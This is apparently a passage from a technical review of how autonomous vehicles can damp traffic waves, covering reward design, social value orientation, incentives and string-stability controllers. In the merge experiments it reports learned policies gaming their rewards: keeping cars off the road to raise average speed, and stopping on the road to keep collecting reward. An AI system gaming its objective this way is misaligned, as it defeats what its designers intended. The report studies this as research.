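One remedy is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the car. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, did this for route choice, a slower decision than braking but one with the same credit problem. They simulated 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt, 40% of them AVs. Each AV's reward was

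−(own travel time) − β × (marginal cost)

where the marginal cost is the total travel time that the AV's presence adds for everyone else. To compute it, the researchers reran each simulated day without that AV, keeping every other car's route and departure time the same. Researchers call rewards built on this kind of comparison difference rewards.

The method takes a lot of computation because every AV needs its own extra simulation for every day of training. About 414 AVs over 10,000 days would need 4.1 million simulations. Psarou and colleagues reduced the number by calculating marginal costs only for the 40% of AVs whose route choices had the largest effect on total travel time. Finding those AVs took 800,000 simulations, so the total was still about 2.5 million. Selfish AVs lengthened human drivers' trips by 1.66% compared with before AVs arrived. The increase was 1.06% when all AVs had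 β = 0.1, and 1.25% when only the chosen 40% did.

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 made the overall change in travel time worse by half a percentage point. This is surprising because, with β = 1 and the other cars' routes fixed, an AV maximises its reward by minimising everyone's total travel time. The likely cause is the learning process. The marginal cost sums small changes in the trips of about a thousand vehicles, and a larger β gives that noisy sum more weight in the reward while hundreds of other AVs are also changing their routes.

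Another approach replaces the extra simulations with an estimate. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, cite the counterfactual multi-agent algorithm, in which a central critic estimates each agent's contribution during training. A simpler option is to train and control AVs only near the place where their actions matter most.

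### Three rewards at a simulated merge

*Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (Cui, Macke and colleagues, 2021) tested that simpler option on a highway. The study is more than five years old, but it still clearly shows how a plausible traffic reward can go wrong.

The first experiment simulated a small merge. A single-lane main road ran for 600 metres to the junction and 100 metres beyond it, and a 200-metre ramp joined it there. The target inflow was 2,000 vehicles an hour on the main road, 10% of them evenly spaced AVs, and 200 human-driven vehicles an hour on the ramp. The IDM modelled the human drivers. Merging cars disturbed the main flow and set off stop-and-go waves.

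One central neural network controlled up to five AVs at a time. It took in each AV's speed, the speeds of the cars directly ahead and behind, and the gaps to both, and it output an acceleration for each AV. Cui and colleagues trained this network with three different rewards. The first, from an existing benchmark called Flow, favoured speeds close to a target and penalised short gaps in front of the AVs. The second was the average speed of all vehicles on the simulated road. The third was outflow, the number of vehicles leaving the road.

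| Reward | Outflow (vehicles/hour) | Inflow (vehicles/hour) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | 1,558 | 1,725 | 7.3 |
| Flow benchmark | 1,725 | 1,769 | 19.0 |
| Average speed | 1,379 | 1,408 | 19.3 |
| Outflow | 1,804 | 1,865 | 16.2 |

Rewarding average speed produced the fastest traffic but the lowest outflow. The policy could score well by keeping cars out of the network, because the average covers only vehicles already on the road. An AV that slows down just after entering leaves no room for the simulator to add the next vehicles. The cars already inside then have a nearly empty road and can accelerate to full speed. Dividing outflow by speed suggests that the road held roughly 20 vehicles per kilometre under this policy, compared with 60 when only humans drove.

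Outflow is harder to game in this way, because cars must enter the road before they can leave it. Rewarding outflow raised it by 16% over human driving, although average speed was lower than with the other two rewards. But outflow counts departures without regard to who waits, so a policy could in principle hold up the 200 ramp cars to keep the 2,000 on the main road moving. Cui and colleagues name limiting the longest delay of any vehicle as another possible objective, but chose to focus on outflow.

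#### Mixing selfish and shared rewards

Cui and colleagues then trained a distributed version in which every AV ran the same network on its own observations and exchanged no messages. Outflow was a poor reward here, because an AV's actions affect outflow mostly after that AV has left the road and stopped collecting rewards. Instead, each AV received a fixed penalty at each step for still being on the road (the selfish part) plus the average speed of all vehicles as a fraction of the maximum (the shared part). In some versions it also received a bonus of 20 on leaving.

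| Selfish weight | Shared weight | Exit bonus | Outflow (vehicles/hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | 1,750 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 1,772 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | None | 1,622 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 1,791 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 1,797 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 20 | 1,741 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 1,750 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 1,745 |
| 0 | 1 | None | 271 |

The collapse to 271 comes from the missing exit bonus. Under a purely shared reward, an AV receives a positive reward at every step it stays on the road and nothing after it leaves, so it can collect more by staying. In the resulting policy, an AV stopped at some point and let the merging vehicles pass at full speed. Average speed over the whole road fell to 1.5 m/s, so the policy did badly even on the objective it was trained to maximise. Cui and colleagues think training got stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

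The purely selfish reward did surprisingly well. It beat human driving by 12% without any bonus, and the best mixture added less than 3% to that. The AVs' interests mostly matched everyone else's in this merge, because a jam at the junction delayed the AVs too. The braking example is harder because helping others always delays the AV.

The differences among the mixtures are too small to identify the best weight. For each setting, Cui and colleagues trained three policies, kept the one with the highest return and ran it in 100 simulations. They also report that performance varied a lot during training. The best distributed policy was statistically indistinguishable from the central one, but it needed more than the five basic numbers. With those alone, outflow was 1,611, barely above human driving. It rose to 1,675 when the AV also received its distance to the junction and the position and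 speed of the next merging car, and to 1,791 when the average speed of traffic up to the junction was added. Cui and colleagues consider all of this available from the car's own sensors, which seems optimistic for traffic several hundred metres ahead.

#### From a small merge to a highway

The larger test used the shape of Interstate 696 in Michigan, reduced to one lane and one ramp, with 3.1 km of main road before the merge and 5.1 km after it. It had hundreds of vehicles instead of tens. Human drivers alone produced an outflow of 937 vehicles an hour. A central network trained on the whole road, with up to 30 AVs and the outflow reward, produced only 367.

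Besides the growth in joint states and actions, Cui and colleagues give two reasons why training on the whole road is hard. First, the reward covers every vehicle, and most vehicles are affected more by their own driving than by the AVs near the merge. Second, an AV's action takes a long time to affect the outflow. At the human drivers' average speed, driving the main road takes more than eight minutes, about half of each simulated run.

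The failed policy let in only 562 vehicles an hour, compared with 2,185 under human driving. Its average speed was 19.6 m/s, the highest of any policy in this test, so ranking the policies by average speed alone would have put the worst one first. The AVs kept cars out even though the reward didn't encourage this, which suggests that a sound metric isn't enough if the algorithm can't connect actions with their results.

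The solution was to apply the policy from the small merge, without further training, only to AVs inside a window around the junction. Elsewhere the AVs drove like humans. Outflow rose to 1,017, or 9% above human driving. Training a new policy inside the window gave 1,013, which was not significantly different, so most of the benefit seems to come from the window itself. The main advantage of transferring the policy was that it cut training time by up to 80%. These results all come from simulations in which AVs made up a fixed 10% of vehicles on the main road. A follow-up, *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* (2021), notes that researchers had generally tested such policies under the same limited conditions they used for training.

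### Social value orientation

Psychologists have a measure for how much weight people give to others, called social value orientation (SVO). Schwarting and colleagues brought it into AV control by expressing it as an angle φ:

reward = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (others' reward)

The ratio of the two weights, tan φ, plays the same role as β in the mixed reward. The table applies the formula to the AV that loses 3 seconds and saves its followers 20.

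| Orientation | φ | Weight on own reward | Weight on others' reward | Value of braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | −16.3 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | +12.0 |
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 | +20 |

The AV brakes at any angle between about 8.5° and 90°. The prosocial setting corresponds to the common reward. A purely altruistic car gives no weight to its own losses, so it would accept an hour's delay to save someone else a second.

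The angle can describe human drivers as well as AVs. Schwarting and colleagues cite psychological studies in which about half of people are prosocial and about 40% individualistic. Their AV estimates a driver's angle by predicting the driver's path at various angles and choosing the angle whose prediction best matches the observed path. They tested the method on 92 recorded human merges. Treating every driver as egoistic reduced the squared error in predicted positions by 5% compared with a model without interaction. Using the best fixed angle reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%. Merging drivers were more competitive than the others.

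Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, used the same formula in the reward for learning AVs at a simulated highway merge. They report that traffic flow and safety were best at an angle between complete selfishness and selflessness. But they designed the scenario so that a car could merge safely only if all the AVs cooperated, which favours altruism. *Learn2Drive* (2025) applies SVO to an AV's acceleration, weighing goals such as the AV's energy efficiency against steadier speeds for the human drivers around it.

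A single angle gives the ratio between two concerns but not their strength. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that it therefore can't distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone, from a selfish one. The paper also argues that a driver usually can't observe another driver's goals, such as which exit they need, and so can realistically care only about things like their safety and comfort. An AV that gives weight to "others' reward" must estimate that reward, and outside a simulator the estimate may be crude.

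### Would owners accept the sacrifice?

Cui and colleagues assume that the AVs are altruistic and share the goal of reducing congestion. That is reasonable for studying what is possible, but the people who buy or ride in these cars might prefer one that doesn't delay them by 3 seconds to help others.

Sometimes AVs give up little by considering other drivers, as the selfish reward at the merge showed. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compares five courtesy strategies and finds that courteous vehicles can benefit too, particularly in heavy traffic. In Psarou and colleagues' simulations, AVs with a small social weight saved slightly more time than selfish ones (3.79% against 3.74%), but this gap is far smaller than the variation between runs.

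The burden can also fall on a few cars. When Psarou and colleagues gave the social reward only to the 10% of AVs with the most influence on traffic, those AVs' trips became 0.18% longer than before automation, while the remaining AVs saved 4.21%. When the 10% were chosen at random, they saved 3.45% and the rest saved 3.78%. The AVs whose cooperation is most useful may therefore have the strongest reason not to cooperate.

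AVs that accept longer delays to help others can also fail to reduce total delay, because human drivers may respond in ways that cancel the benefit. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) analyses a stretch of highway where an entrance and an exit lie close together. Through traffic in the lane beside the ramps can stay there or move over, and more selfish drivers move over than is best for traffic as a whole. If some AVs stay, that lane becomes less attractive, so human drivers move over in their place and restore the original split. Total delay starts to fall only when no human drivers are left to do this. In the paper's numerical example, that happens at about 60% AVs, and delay reaches its minimum at about 70%. Between those points, the AVs' own delay rises significantly. The result depends on human drivers having another lane to use, so drivers behind an AV on a single-lane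 road can't cancel its smoothing of traffic this way. For route choice, *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) derives conditions under which altruistic AVs lower the total cost, raise it or leave it unchanged.

Evidence on whether people would use a cooperative setting is indirect. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative German survey in which participants chose manoeuvres for an AV on a screen and were willing to take risks themselves for the benefit of other road users. The survey tested willingness to accept risk, not lost time. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people played a game in which a group had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, and they cooperated more when an artificial agent played on their behalf.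 Committing to a policy in advance may make generosity easier than deciding at each moment, but neither result shows that people would leave a cooperative setting on during a daily commute.

#### Payments and fleets

Payment is the most direct way to reconcile passengers' interests with what is good for traffic overall. *Optimization-based incentivization and control scheme for autonomous traffic* (2020) proposes a method for choosing which vehicles to pay and how to control them, on the expectation that passengers would want some incentive before letting their car help traffic. *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2021) uses prices to influence the routes that customers of an autonomous service choose, based on how they trade time against money.

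If everyone values an hour at $20, the braking AV loses 1.7 cents and its followers gain 11 cents in total. Any payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off. But the followers have no practical way to pay, and each would prefer that the others did. Proving that the AV lost 3 seconds would also require estimating what would have happened otherwise. A fixed discount on tolls or insurance for cars that run a cooperative policy looks more workable than a payment for each manoeuvre.

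Fleet ownership can make braking worthwhile without any payment. A company that owns the braking AV and a share f of the 20 followers gains −3 + 20f seconds, so braking saves it time overall once it owns more than 15% of them. A company with a dominant fleet would therefore take more of the benefit into account than several competing companies would. At a 5% penetration rate, however, the company would own one follower on average and would still choose not to brake. *Incentive Systems for Fleets of New Mobility Services* (2023) combines ownership with payment. A planner pays organisations to change their vehicles' routes and travel times, and compensates them for the time lost. The paper predicts that this will be more efficient than paying individual drivers, because an organisation has more flexibility and more power to change traffic.

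#### Rules and the design of traffic systems

A public authority could also set the rules. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, treat this as mechanism design, the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which people who pursue their own goals produce a good overall result. They simulated the 314-metre ring from the Japanese stadium experiment, with human drivers who each maximised their own utility. The authority controlled one setting, the speed at which a single connected AV would like to travel. It chose that speed to maximise

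V − ωR

where V is the average speed of all the cars, R is the difference between the fastest and the slowest, and ω is the importance of smoothness.

With 30 cars on the ring, the AV behaved like a human driver when its preferred speed was above about 6.3 m/s, and the jam persisted. Traffic flowed freely when the preferred speed was between about 2.5 and 6.3 m/s. Below 2.5 m/s, the AV slowed all the traffic. The best setting was close to 6.3 m/s for most values of ω, so it depended little on the authority's exact priorities. Depending on the number of cars, one AV at its best setting raised average speed by 5.6 to 20.5% and cut the range of speeds by 54 to 82%.

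This is a strong result for traffic, but it tells us little about whether owners would accept a sacrifice. Cars can't overtake on a single-lane ring, so over many laps the AV travels as fast as the others and benefits as much as they do. On an open highway, most of the benefit may go to the cars behind the one that slows down. Shen and colleagues' scheme also doesn't pay the AV's owner, because the authority sets the speed.

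The researchers suggest that, to put the scheme into practice, the authority could control enough connected AVs directly, recommend a speed to drivers who use adaptive cruise control, or enforce a variable speed advisory for all traffic. They describe drivers' willingness to follow the recommendation as "unproven". The advisory for all traffic gave the largest improvement in their simulations and would keep any one owner from bearing the burden alone, but it would work only if a substantial share of drivers obeyed it.

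## The shared traffic state and local feedback control

When one AV slows down, the change reaches other AVs through the gaps and speeds of the cars between them. On a single lane, this effect travels almost entirely backward because drivers react mainly to the car in front. An AV can therefore calm only the traffic behind it, and only through human drivers whose reactions its designer can't choose.

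Local feedback control is the simplest way to try to stop a traffic wave. Many times a second, the AV measures its own speed and the motion of a few nearby cars, then uses a fixed formula to adjust its speed. It doesn't plan ahead or solve a joint problem with the other AVs. Whether this works depends on how much each human driver enlarges a disturbance.

### The gain from one car to the next

Zheng, Wang and Li (2018), in *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, start from steady traffic, in which every car keeps the same speed and the same gap. They then look at small departures from that state. Let sᵢ and vᵢ be the amounts by which car i's gap and speed differ from their steady values, with car i−1 in front. For small departures, any smooth car-following formula is close to a linear one:

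dsᵢ/dt = vᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ

dvᵢ/dt = α₁sᵢ − α₂vᵢ + α₃vᵢ₋₁

In the first line, the gap grows when the leader is faster. In the second, α₁, α₂ and α₃ measure how strongly the driver responds to the gap, the driver's own speed and the leader's speed, respectively. These coefficients are the slopes of the car-following formula at the steady state, so they change with traffic speed. For the Intelligent Driver Model with the German freeway values, at 10 m/s and a steady gap of 18 metres, α₁ = 0.080, α₂ = 0.495 and α₃ = 0.364.

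Now suppose the leader's speed rises and falls in a regular ripple with frequency ω, in radians per second. The follower settles into a ripple of the same frequency but a different size. The ratio of the two sizes is the gain, and substituting the ripple into the equations gives

gain² = (α₁² + α₃²ω²) / [(α₁ − ω²)² + α₂²ω²]

Multiplying this out shows that the gain exceeds 1 whenever ω² is less than 2α₁ + α₃² − α₂². No ripple grows if

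α₂² − α₃² − 2α₁ ≥ 0

For the drivers above, the left side is 0.245 − 0.133 − 0.160 = −0.048, so slow ripples grow. The ripple with the largest gain, 1.03, repeats about every 44 seconds. At 25 m/s, with gaps of 51 metres, the left side is slightly positive for the same drivers, so ripples shrink.

The equations also give the time a slow change takes to reach the follower, which is (α₂ − α₃)/α₁, or 1.6 seconds. The follower starts 23 metres behind, counting the length of a car, and drives 16 metres in that time, so it repeats the change about 7 metres behind where the car ahead made it. The disturbance therefore moves backwards at nearly 15 km/h, the speed that Treiber and colleagues observed on freeways. It reaches the twentieth car after 33 seconds.

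These drivers respond instantly, unlike real ones. Molnár, Hopka and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Rings on Highways*, give their simulated drivers a delay of 0.8 seconds. With their other parameters, the highest gain works out at 1.002 without the delay and 1.031 with it. Leaving reaction time out of a model can therefore make unstable human traffic look almost stable.

### String stability and head-to-tail stability

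A car is string stable if its gain is at most 1 at every frequency. A whole line is head-to-tail stable if every ripple is smaller at the last car than at the first, even if it grows somewhere in between. Gains multiply along the line, so a line with n identical human drivers of gain H and one AV of gain A is head-to-tail stable when

A × Hⁿ < 1

at every frequency.

If each human driver amplifies a speed ripple by a factor of 1.05, the ripple grows to 1.05²⁰ = 2.65 times its original size after 20 drivers. One AV can cancel that growth only if its own gain is below 1/2.65, or about 0.38, meaning that its speed varies by less than about 0.38 m/s when the speed of the car ahead varies by 1 m/s. In general, one AV can offset n human drivers only if n ≤ −log A / log H, where A is the AV's gain and H is the gain of each human driver. With H = 1.05, an AV with a gain of 0.5 could offset 14 drivers,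 and an AV with a gain of 0.8 only 4. The gains depend on frequency, so the lowest limit across all frequencies applies, and it may not occur at the frequency where human drivers amplify ripples most.

The AV's place in the line doesn't change the product, but it does change how large a ripple the drivers experience. If the AV is at the front, the ripple falls to 0.38 of its original size and grows back to full size by the end of the line. If the AV is at the back, all 20 drivers sit through a growing ripple, and the AV has to damp it after it has grown to 2.65 times its original size. The AV can't damp a ripple strongly while keeping a short, steady gap. If the original ripple is 1 m/s and repeats every 44 seconds, the gap in front of an AV at the back has to swing by at least 12 metres either way.

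All of this holds only for small disturbances. Treiber and colleagues' simulations included densities at which only large disturbances grew, and a linear analysis would also classify traffic at those densities as stable.

### Can one AV stabilise a ring of human drivers?

Zheng and colleagues considered one AV and n−1 identical human drivers on a single-lane ring and asked whether the linearised system is controllable and whether it is stabilisable. A system is controllable if a suitable input can steer it to any state. It is stabilisable if a suitable input can keep every departure from the steady state bounded and make it die out, except for quantities that nothing can change.

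They proved that the ring is not completely controllable, because the gaps must always add up to the length of the road, however the AV drives. But the ring is stabilisable for any number of human drivers and any positive coefficients with α₂ > α₃. For most coefficients, the sum of the gaps is the only thing the AV can't control. In the special case α₁ − α₂α₃ + α₃² = 0, the AV also can't influence n−1 other patterns of motion, but these fade by themselves.

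The proof is strong because it covers human drivers with no special training. But it makes the restrictive assumptions that drivers respond without delay, disturbances are small, and the AV can accelerate or brake as hard as the formula requires. The controller that Zheng and colleagues design also needs the gap and speed of every car on the ring and a model of human driving. They doubt that one AV could control very many drivers in practice.

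They also found that an AV can raise the steady speed. If the AV follows closely, the human drivers have more room and go faster. The upper limit is the speed they would choose if the AV took up no space at all. In my example of 20 cars on a 400-metre ring, using the speed curve from the paper's example, the normal speed is 15 m/s and the limit is about 16.7 m/s. Zheng and colleagues report gains of over 6% with 5% AVs in simulation. On my example ring, a 6% gain would leave 9 metres between the AV's front bumper and its leader's. That includes a car's length, so the actual gap would be about 4 metres at 57 km/h, which is too short to be safe.

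In *Stabilizing traffic with autonomous vehicles*, Wu, Bayen and Mehta studied an AV that responds only to the car ahead. They required that its coefficients stay within comfortable acceleration limits, that its gap not differ too much from normal, and that no disturbance grow from one end of the line to the other. They assumed a single lane of identical human drivers who follow the Intelligent Driver Model without delay, and searched numerically for the AV that could offset the most drivers. One AV was enough for up to 16 human drivers in all traffic conditions, a penetration rate of 6%. With fewer than 3% AVs, traffic was still stable over a wider range of densities than with humans alone.

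The best controller Wu and colleagues found does not respond to the gap to the vehicle ahead. It responds to the speed difference with strength 0.103 and to its own departure from the normal speed with strength 0.2. For slow changes, its gain is therefore 0.103/0.303, or 0.34, which is very good damping. The gain is the same for a permanent change, so if the leader slows by 3 m/s for good, this AV slows by about 1 m/s and keeps closing at 2 m/s. Wu and colleagues call the condition unreasonable and suggest requiring some response to the gap, plus nonlinear rules for emergencies. The 6% figure is best read as a lower limit under favourable assumptions.

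### Open roads, several AVs and several lanes

An AV can control traffic more easily on a ring than on a highway because the cars ahead of it on a ring are also behind it, so it can set the speed of the whole ring by slowing down. On a straight road, an AV that drives more slowly than its leader falls behind without slowing the cars ahead. New disturbances also keep arriving from traffic ahead on a highway, while on a ring they come only from the same small group of drivers.

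Molnár and colleagues show that an AV that reacts only to traffic ahead cannot offset the amplification from an endless line of human drivers if the human gain is above 1 at some frequency. Hⁿ then grows without bound as the line gets longer, and only an AV with zero gain could cancel that growth. Such an AV would have to ignore the car in front. So Zheng and colleagues' result for any number of drivers on a ring does not carry over to an endless line on a highway.

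More AVs solve this problem, and they don't have to exchange messages. With a human gain of 1.05, an AV with a gain just below 0.38 after every 20 drivers keeps the ripple from exceeding 2.65 times its original size. Each AV runs the same short formula however many others there are, so the scheme scales well. Spreading the AVs out limits the ripple's growth. Two such AVs together at the back of 40 drivers would have the same total effect, but only after the ripple had grown to 7 times its original size. Zheng and colleagues proved that a ring with several AVs remains stabilisable, and report that cooperating AVs can smooth the traffic with less time and energy.

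The share of AVs needed to stabilize traffic depends heavily on the drivers and the delays. In one simulation by Molnár and colleagues, with delays for both humans and AVs, every fourth car was an AV and the last car braked about as much as the first. They consider stability hard to achieve with 10% AVs or fewer unless the AVs use information from the vehicles behind them. That 10% is well above Wu and colleagues' figure of 6%.

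None of these proofs include the effects of multiple lanes. A car that changes lanes can start a wave in the lane it enters and relieve one in the lane it leaves. Stern and colleagues point out that a large gap in front of an AV may lead to more lane changes, and so undo some of the smoothing. An AV needs that gap most while it is absorbing a wave. Molnár and colleagues expect drivers to overtake less if the AV takes account of the traffic behind it, but leave the question to future work.

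### Local feedback laws

#### FollowerStopper

Stern and colleagues designed FollowerStopper to hold a chosen speed U whenever that is safe. It compares the gap with three thresholds:

| Gap to the leader | Speed the controller commands |
|---|---|
| Below x₁ | 0 |
| Between x₁ and x₂ | Rises from 0 to the leader's speed |
| Between x₂ and x₃ | Rises from the leader's speed to U |
| Above x₃ | U |

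(If the leader is faster than U, the controller uses U in place of the leader's speed.)

The thresholds are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres when the AV is not closing in. When it is, they grow by c²/(2d), where c is the closing speed and d is 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 m/s² respectively. Suppose U is 7.5 m/s and the AV is closing at 1 m/s on a leader travelling at 6 m/s. The thresholds become 4.8, 5.75 and 7 metres. The controller commands 6.9 m/s at a gap of 6.5 metres and about 3.1 m/s at 5.3 metres. If the AV were closing at 3 m/s, it would begin to slow at 15 metres.

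The AV damps waves by staying at U when the leader surges ahead, which lets the gap open. When the leader brakes for the next wave, the AV uses up that gap instead of braking. This works only if U is close to the average speed of the traffic, which FollowerStopper has no way to determine.

#### The PI controller with saturation

Stern and colleagues' second controller, called "PI with saturation", estimates the average speed. PI stands for proportional-integral, a standard type of controller that responds to both the present error and the error accumulated over time. "Saturation" means that limits take over when the gap to the vehicle ahead is very short or very long.

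The controller first averages the AV's own speed over the last 38 seconds to get U. It then sets a target slightly above U if the gap is long:

target = U + 1 m/s × (gap − 7)/23

with the fraction held between 0 and 1, so that the AV closes a gap of 30 metres or more at 1 m/s above the average. Finally, it blends the target with the leader's speed and its own previous command:

new command = β × [α × target + (1 − α) × leader's speed] + (1 − β) × old command

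The weight α is 0 when the gap equals the safety distance, which is at least 4 metres, and reaches 1 when the gap is 2 metres longer. The weight β is 1 − α/2. The AV therefore copies its leader at once at short gaps and moves gradually towards the target at longer ones.

Suppose U and the old command are both 6.5 m/s, the gap is 12 metres, and the leader speeds up to 7.5 m/s. The target is 6.7 m/s and the new command is 6.6 m/s, so the AV barely responds to the surge. If the gap is instead 5 metres and the leader has slowed to 5 m/s, α and the leader's speed both affect the command, which drops to 5.9 m/s.

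#### Adaptive and cooperative cruise control

Ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a gap to the car ahead using the car's own sensors. Molnár and colleagues write a simple version as

acceleration = α × (V(gap) − v) + β × (leader's speed − v)

where v is the AV's speed and V(gap) is the speed the designer considers right for that gap. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds a radio link, so that the AV also learns what other cars are doing and can respond before the change reaches its leader. Wu and colleagues cite single-lane experiments in which cars with ACC, one behind another, amplified speed changes and cars with CACC did not.

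A single CACC car among human drivers achieves less. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation of a circular road, one such car stopped a disturbance from growing, but small waves persisted for a long time. Their controller, which took every car's motion into account, removed these waves quickly.

#### Watching the cars behind

An AV can also respond to the traffic behind it, which it is meant to help. Molnár and colleagues add the term β_B × (tail car's speed − v) to the cruise-control formula, where the tail car is a human-driven car some way back that sends its speed by radio. They call the resulting loop a virtual ring, a concept from earlier experiments in which three cars followed one another on a straight highway and the first responded to the last.

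With the paper's settings (α = 0.4, β = 0.5, β_B = 0.2), suppose an AV is travelling at 14 m/s with a gap suited to 15 m/s. If its leader slows to 12 m/s, ordinary ACC brakes at 0.6 m/s². The extra term for the tail car, which is still doing 16 m/s, adds 0.4 m/s², so the AV brakes at only 0.2 m/s². Later, when the leader is back at 15 m/s and the tail car has slowed to 10 m/s, ACC alone would accelerate at 0.9 m/s², but the extra term reduces that to 0.1 m/s². Because the AV brakes less and recovers more slowly, the drivers behind it have less to overreact to.

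In a simulated line of 12 cars, one AV receiving radio data from the tail car, ten cars behind it, kept every follower's slowdown smaller than the leader's. The AV used 2–3% less energy than with ACC when the tail car was at least five cars back. The tail car saved 6–8% when it was at least 14 cars back, which gives its owner a reason to keep the radio on. The AV's gap varied more, but it stayed far from a collision in the simulation.

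The extra information also has limits. Molnár and colleagues found no settings that made the line fully stable once four human drivers followed the AV, assuming a realistic response to the gap. When the AV had no car ahead, stable settings still existed with ten human drivers behind it.

### The ring-road test

Stern and colleagues tested the first two controllers on their 260-metre ring in Arizona. They ran three experiments of 7 to 10 minutes each. In each one, a person drove the AV normally until a wave had formed and lasted at least 45 seconds, and then wave-damping control began. Experiment A used FollowerStopper with 21 cars, including the AV. Experiment B also had 21 cars, but a trained driver controlled the AV instead of software and was told to hold 14 and later 16 miles per hour unless safety required a lower speed. Experiment C used the PI controller with 22 cars.

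For each experiment, the table compares the period with waves to the best controlled period. The figures cover all the cars, not just the AV.

| | A: FollowerStopper | B: trained driver | C: PI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
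| Flow (vehicles per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

In the best case, one car in 21 cut everyone's fuel use by more than 40% and almost eliminated hard braking. Flow rose by 14%.

The changes within experiment A are better evidence than the headline figures because they show the effect appearing and disappearing. The researchers raised U in steps. At 6.5 m/s the wave weakened, and at 7.5 m/s, almost exactly the average speed of the traffic, it vanished. At 8 m/s, U was higher than the traffic's average speed, so the AV kept catching up with its leader, and a wave returned. When the researchers lowered U to 7.5 m/s, the traffic calmed again, and when they switched the controller off, the wave came back.

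Experiment B suggests that the rule matters more than the automation, since a person with a speedometer got much of the benefit. In both A and B, however, someone outside the car chose the speed. Only the PI controller worked without that help, and it performed less well. A second wave formed while it was running, though it damped that one too, and flow fell slightly.

There are several reasons not to apply these percentages to a highway. Each controller had only one run, and the table shows results from its best period. The cars moved at about 25 km/h, and the instructions to close gaps made waves more likely. The PI controller's 38-second average covered a full pass through the wave because a lap took about that long, but on a highway the time needed to pass through a wave isn't known in advance. The ring also had no lane changes, ramps or new disturbances from ahead, and it let the AV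 set the pace for every car. The experiment shows that a simple local rule can damp a wave created by human drivers, but not how many such cars a highway needs.

### Cruise control already on sale

Many ordinary cars already have ACC. If it were string stable, highways would be acquiring wave-damping cars without any special effort.

For *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), Gunter, Janssen and colleagues drove a 2015 luxury electric car behind another car and recorded its speed and the gap between the cars at the shortest and longest following settings. They fitted a car-following model to the data from each setting. Both fitted models were string unstable, so a line of such cars could enlarge a disturbance into a jam. But they also found that lines of moderate size damped some disturbances.

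The gain formula explains how both can be true. *Traffic Smoothing Through Automated Vehicle Control with Optimal Parameter Selection* (Wang, Acedo Aguilar and Velez-Reyes, 2025) uses a model of this type for cruise control, with values it credits partly to Gunter's work. With those values, ripples that repeat less often than about every 36 seconds grow, and more frequent ones shrink. A 20-second ripple falls by half at each car. A ripple that repeats about once a minute has a gain of 1.25, well above the 1.03 calculated earlier for human drivers. An AV with a gain of 0.38 at that frequency could offset only four of these cruise-control cars.

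*Model based string stability* covers one car. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) describes field tests of seven systems on the market, and notes that the radio links behind the best experimental results were not yet available on commercial cars. Later researchers treat commercial systems as string unstable. For example, Alanqary, Bayen and colleagues (2025) say in *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* that deployed systems amplify stop-and-go waves much as their simulated human drivers do. The tested cars date from 2019 or earlier, so newer systems may behave differently. Still, the number of cars with automatic speed control is a poor guide to how well traffic will damp waves, because some of those cars may amplify them.

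### How much better could local control be?

Alanqary and colleagues tried to find how much AVs could smooth traffic at best. They simulated 20 cars in a single lane behind a leader whose speed came from a recording of stop-and-go traffic on Interstate 24 in Nashville. An optimiser chose the AVs' accelerations to minimise the sum of squared accelerations over all 20 cars, while keeping each AV's gap to the car ahead between 5 and 120 metres. It used the leader's entire future trajectory, which no real AV would have. The optimiser repeatedly simulated the traffic, worked backwards to calculate how each AV acceleration affected the total, and adjusted the accelerations slightly to reduce it.

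| AVs among the 20 cars | Reduction in squared acceleration | Reduction in fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 16% |
| 2 | 77% | 21% |
| 3 | 82% | 24% |
| 5 | 85% | 26% |

The first AV, directly behind the leader, produced most of the benefit. It slowed early and gradually, opened a large gap before the leader braked, and so kept a steadier speed. The steep fall in returns from adding more AVs may be partly due to the optimiser. Alanqary and colleagues noticed that the last of the five AVs still drove unevenly and never used its full gap, perhaps because an AV near the back has little effect on the total, which gives the optimiser little information for improving how that AV drives.

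Alanqary and colleagues then repeated the optimisation with a "greedy" objective that counted only the AVs' own accelerations, to test whether an AV's objective needs to include the drivers behind it, the issue that mixed rewards raise. With one AV, including the human drivers lowered total acceleration by only 1.4%. An AV that drives smoothly to reduce its own acceleration already helps its followers. With five AVs the difference was 11.6%, which they take as a sign that greedy AVs cooperate less effectively.

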